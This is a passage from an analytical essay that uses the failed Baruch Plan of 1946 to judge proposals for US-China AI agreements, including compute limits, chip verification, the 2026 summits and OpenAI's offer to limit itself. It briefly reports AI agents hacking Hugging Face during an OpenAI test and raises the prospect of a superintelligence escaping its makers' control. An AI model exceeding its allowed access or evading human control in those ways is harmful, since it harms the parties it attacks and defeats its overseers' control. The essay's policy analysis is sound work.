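In a 2025 study, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, treat the Baruch Plan as a warning for AI agreements. According to Hatz, they conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that a rival will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. They doubt that many countries will agree on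 AI until the major powers share some idea of "AI stability".

The warning is sound, but unfair terms explain only part of the Soviet refusal. Sobolev told Lindsay privately that Moscow wanted no outside control, and the secret directive of 1948 shows that Soviet officials feared a control body even under quotas, so fairer terms might not have been enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also locks in the lead of the states that already had bombs, but most governments signed it anyway, partly because they wanted their neighbours to promise not to build them. This suggests that the United States and China could more easily agree to hold everyone else back than to limit each other. Hatz notes that critics already accuse such "club" schemes of dividing the world into those who have the technology and those who don't.

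Hatz's own review covers 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. It defends the comparison by arguing that most of its uses do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for strategy, shows them what is unlikely to work, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. For example, a government official who would dismiss the idea of an international AI authority has a little more reason to take it seriously after learning that Truman proposed one for atomic energy.

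That last benefit is plausible, but the review is weak evidence for it. Hatz selected works that explicitly draw on the nuclear case for advice about AI, and people who think the comparison is useless rarely write such works. The 43 works show that researchers find the comparison helpful, but not that any official has changed a policy because of it.

Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, after studying Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, rejected the idea of leaving AI safety research until just before powerful systems arrive. Ord argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, so the leader would have little time to be careful. If he is right, waiting to negotiate an agreement until one country is safely ahead may not work either.

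### Gibbons's objection

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, thinks the comparison is leading American policy astray. She points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that the Secretary of Energy called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. People can therefore use the same history to argue for racing as easily as for international control.

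Gibbons also compares an American president, who can launch nuclear weapons alone, with the head of an AI company, who can release a model more or less alone. She thinks the comparison helps people see the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage when fired, a model does its damage later, when some of its many users misuse it. She quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to releasing such a capability to the public.

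This is a serious objection to copying the Atomic Development Authority. The Authority's accountants could have weighed the uranium going in and out of a plant because nobody was selling plutonium to the public. An AI authority that watched only how models are made would miss much of the danger. The objection applies less to using the case to study how two suspicious governments bargain over something both want and both fear, because governments can worry about cheating, spies and the order of concessions whatever the technology is.

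### What has changed since 1946

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants, so a president could have given them up with the Senate's consent. Private companies now build the most capable AI and earn money from it. A treaty would bind them only through national laws, which they would lobby to shape. Their leaders also speak directly to international bodies, as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face did when they briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026 (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

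No country has a monopoly on advanced AI either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. The gap in chips is probably wider. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said China was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He had an interest in saying so, because he was defending his government's restrictions on chip sales.

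As Blackett's argument implied, a small gap between competitors makes one part of the bargain easier, because both sides could stop at the same time without either having to disarm first. But a small gap also lets a cheat take the lead quickly. In a 2022 model of technology races that Hatz describes, Stafford and colleagues found that races between closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous.

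Limits on AI would also do more economic harm than limits on uranium would have done in 1946, when atomic power had no customers. Businesses across the economy already use AI, and often the same model can write software for a bank and help someone break into one. Denaturing failed to make plutonium unusable in weapons, and nobody has found a way to block a general-purpose model's harmful uses while keeping its legitimate ones.

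An AI agreement would be harder to check than an atomic one in that a model is a file, which a thief can copy in minutes while the owner keeps the original. Inspection based on counting models therefore could not work. Checking would be easier in that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories make. These chips are the closest AI equivalent of uranium, and they are scarcer than uranium turned out to be.

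The superpowers eventually reached a point where more weapons added little, but nobody has identified such a point for AI. A government that thinks a slightly better system might be decisive will worry about small violations, much as U.S. officials worried about three hidden bombs.

AI may differ from the bomb in one way that favours an agreement. Governments could control the bombs they built, so in 1946 winning the race was clearly better than losing it. If a superintelligent system would escape its makers' control, winning would be no better than losing, and both governments would gain by stopping. This is like lowering the value of an arms race in the bargaining example with invented numbers, but it works only if both governments believe they would lose control. Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI will become, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945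 had shown everyone what the bomb could do.

### Questions for anyone who claims a missed chance

A window here means a period in which governments could have reached an agreement that they could not have reached before or after it. The atomic case suggests six questions to ask about any claimed window.

| Question | What happened with the atom | What would help to answer it for AI |
|---|---|---|
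| Was there a text that both sides could have signed? | The American text won ten votes, none of them from Moscow or its ally | A draft that officials of both countries have worked on |
| Would the leader have accepted limits? | Washington would scrap its bombs only at the end | Internal plans for what to give up, and when |
| Would the rival have accepted them? | Stalin approved "control" without saying what inspectors could see | Secret instructions that include a fallback position |
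| Could each side have checked? | Inspectors might have found a large programme but missed a small one | Trials of monitoring in working data centres |
| Would the deal have lasted? | The Berlin blockade would have tested it early | Estimates of how fast each side could restart |
| How small a change was needed? | The easiest changes would have altered little | A named decision that somebody could have taken differently |

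A claim that a chance was missed needs good answers to all of the first five questions. Someone who was 80 per cent confident of each answer would be only 33 per cent confident of all five (0.8⁵) if the answers were independent. The true figure would be somewhat higher because they are not quite independent, since a leader is readier to accept limits when it can check that the other side is keeping to them. The last question is a different sort of test. Almost any agreement was possible if enough of the past had been different, so a claim that someone missed a chance is interesting only if that person could have taken it.

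People who know the atomic case make two opposite mistakes with it.

The failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 is only weak evidence that rivals can never agree to control a powerful technology. Suppose someone at first thinks it equally likely that such agreements are impossible and that they succeed one time in five. A single failure is certain in the first case and 80 per cent likely in the second, so it should raise that person's belief in impossibility from 50 to only about 56 per cent. The failure also had causes that may not recur, including Stalin, the American nuclear monopoly and the lack of surveillance satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several less ambitious agreements once some of those conditions had changed.

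The second mistake is to infer from a serious proposal that agreement was near. The Baruch Plan had months of expert work behind it, the president's approval and a 10–0 vote, but no known document shows a Soviet official working out what Moscow could concede on inspection. Governments prepare detailed proposals to reach an agreement, but also to look reasonable if the other side refuses. Groves advised patient negotiation in 1946 partly for the second reason.

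The literature that Hatz reviews makes the second mistake slightly easier to make. Several works find that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals "politically viable". The years after Hiroshima are a good example if that means ministers will discuss an idea they would normally dismiss, but not if it means both governments might sign. People who say in 2026 that a window is open often have evidence only for the first meaning, such as speeches, polls and the number of proposals in circulation.

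### A detailed proposal

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long argued that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until someone knows how to make it safe.

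The main limit is on training, the process that creates a model. The proposal would ban any new training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI. The coalition would also ban some research into algorithms, because better methods get more out of the same amount of computing.

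A draft AI agreement now exists, which was not true a few years ago. But researchers at a private institute wrote it, and neither government has adopted it. It has less official standing than the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a State Department committee had requested. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist, and they want a draft to be ready if it appears. Starting early has some value, since the consultants of 1946 had to devise their scheme in less than two months.

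Washington and Beijing could each find the terms unfair. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the deal "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", because American companies could no longer pull further ahead. To Beijing, a freeze could look more like what Boudreaux and colleagues warn against, because American companies would keep using the better models they had already trained, while Chinese companies could not train bigger ones to match them. The proposal does avoid one of Baruch's problems. At first the United States and China would be the only members of the council that governs the agreement, so no majority friendly to one could outvote the other. But with only two members, the council could hardly act against one that cheated.

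The coalition would find chips through sales records, intelligence, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster at that limit would perform roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, since each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ but manages perhaps half that in practice.

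| Hidden chips | Approximate cost | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (the legal limit) | $500,000 | 20 kilowatts | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,600 | $50 million | 2 megawatts | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 16,000 | $500 million | 20 megawatts | 1–2 days | 5 months |

The legal limit therefore works for small clusters, which would take years to break the ban. But a government that hid 1,600 chips could break it in two weeks. The cluster would cost $50 million, which a great power can easily afford, and draw two megawatts, a load an ordinary factory can have. The resulting model would only be somewhat smaller than the existing DeepSeek-R1, however. The government would have to hide about 16,000 chips, with their power supply and cooling, to train a model a hundred times larger within six months. As with atomic energy, inspectors would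 have a fair chance of catching a large violation but would probably miss a small one.

How much small clusters matter depends on algorithms. If better methods let a hidden cluster do in 2030 what needed a huge data centre in 2026, the limits would have to come down, and the two governments would have to agree on each reduction. The ban on research is meant to slow such improvements, but it is much harder to check than a ban on chips because people can develop algorithms without a special facility. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants faced the same difficulty when they realised that inspectors would have to keep track of a country's scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that their scheme creates some risk of authoritarian government and that inspection could leak secrets.

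At first, inspectors would need continuous access to the chips. Later, devices built into the chips might report what kind of work the chips were doing and little else, much like the sensor at a Soviet factory gate under the INF Treaty. If such devices worked, they would ease the trade-off between checking and security that made inspection so dangerous for Stalin. But that is a demanding condition, because both governments would have to trust hardware that one of them had probably designed.

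The deal would be easy to leave. Both countries would still have their chips, engineers and old models, and whichever restarted first would gain a lead of a few weeks or months. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by governments that are "very ASI-concerned" (deeply worried about artificial superintelligence) to hold together and bring in other countries. That may be right, but an agreement would then require a huge change in the views of both countries' leaders, who would have to become convinced that superintelligence might destroy them.

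### A second proposal and its price

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a plan that calls for different concessions. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modelled on nuclear deterrence.

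The AI Futures Project's plan resembles the strategic balance that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed to create with the Authority's plants. It would meet Boudreaux and colleagues' objection better than MIRI's freeze would, because China would not remain behind. It would also make some kinds of cheating easier to notice, since any secret research would break the rules. The plan would be easier for China than MIRI's freeze but much harder for the United States, which would have to publish what its companies had spent fortunes to learn.

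Larsen and colleagues wrote their plan as a story because they believe most policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. That exercise would have helped the American planners of 1946, who failed to say at what stage the United States would give up its bombs. But readers tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Larsen and colleagues guard against this by calling the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The deal they describe in 2029 is therefore not evidence that such a deal will be possible then.

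### What the governments have agreed

Official diplomacy has moved faster than most people expected a year ago, but its scope has been much narrower. The UN General Assembly opened in September 2026 after AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during an OpenAI test. According to a summary of the week by Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strict limits, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". He also reported that twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing", and that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

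The ten votes for Baruch's report in 1946 show how little such declarations settle while a country that would have to accept the limits stays out.

Trump received Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. Xi said that AI should develop "always under human control", while Trump posted that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The statements do not necessarily conflict, because a government can favour human control while opposing any binding limit. Stalin also publicly endorsed strict control of atomic energy in 1946.

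The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but Berkowitz noted that nobody had said what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also described the result differently. The White House said that both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), while the Chinese statement announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference is trivial, but it shows the risk of relying on one government's press release to learn the other's position.

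Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Bessent was more supportive, saying before the next summit that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on chips for China. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Udinmwen's *Trump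 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work.

These results pass the first test, because both governments accepted them, but they were easy to accept because they require very little. Neither country has to stop training any AI system or admit an inspector. A promise to keep humans in charge of major attacks is also almost impossible to check, because an outsider watching a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose the target. Moscow agreed just as readily to a UN commission on atomic energy in December 1945, and Byrnes learned nothing from that about whether it would accept inspection.

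Small agreements can still be useful. An incident channel might prevent a panic even if the two countries never limit anything. If they exchange testing methods, each will reveal something about what its models can do, which a government only pretending to cooperate would be reluctant to do. Kydd's work on trust suggests paying more attention to such steps than to statements about guardrails.

### A company's offer to limit itself

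On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human control as both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each step up.

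Nobody in 1946 could make such an offer. Oppenheimer could advise the government, but he could not promise to stop making plutonium. A proposal from a leading developer is therefore better evidence that the leader might accept limits than a proposal from a campaigner. The evidence is still modest, because the offer requires nothing of the developer until its competitors agree. OpenAI could also benefit from the limits, since a leading company may be able to afford expensive safeguards more easily than its rivals.

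The measure would also be hard for outsiders to verify. Constantin reports that OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A company can easily calculate this for its own model, but a competitor or a foreign government would need access to the model or would have to trust the company's figure. The companies also could not settle the matter among themselves. OpenAI acknowledges in its statement that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, and Chinese companies would need Beijing's permission to hold back or to let anyone check.

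### What outsiders cannot know yet

Suppose someone claims that the White House summit of September 2026 was a missed chance, because Xi was open to safeguards and Trump turned them down. One strength of this claim is that the change it requires is small, since only one man would have had to decide differently. Another is that there is good evidence about the American side, because Trump said publicly that he did not want new limits.

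But this is Chace's argument about 1945 in a new setting, with the same unsupported assumption that the other government would have accepted something substantial. In his public remark, Xi did not specify which limits he had in mind, whether they would apply to China's own companies, or whether foreign inspectors could visit Chinese data centres. Because American officials argue in front of reporters and Chinese officials mostly do not, an outsider can see the American obstacles and may wrongly suppose that there were no others. Historians of the atomic talks had a similar problem because American archives opened decades before Soviet ones.

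Engineers can already study whether chips can report their own use, and anyone can read the draft treaties. But nobody outside the American and Chinese governments knows whether Beijing has a fallback position on inspection, what Trump would want in return for a limit, or whether either government has asked its own experts which sites it could safely open. Such information can stay secret for decades, and scholars waited about half a century to see Stalin's instructions to Molotov. There may also be little to find, because the two governments may not have decided what they want on AI, just as Truman had not made up his mind about Stimson's proposal in September 1945.

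Until such papers appear, the best guide is what a government does that requires real sacrifice. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they publish a definition of an AI incident, the channel will work better, but outsiders will learn little about whether either government would accept limits, because agreeing on a definition requires little sacrifice. If each names even one large data centre that the other's experts may visit, that will be much stronger evidence, since Moscow never made a comparable offer while the atomic talks lasted.
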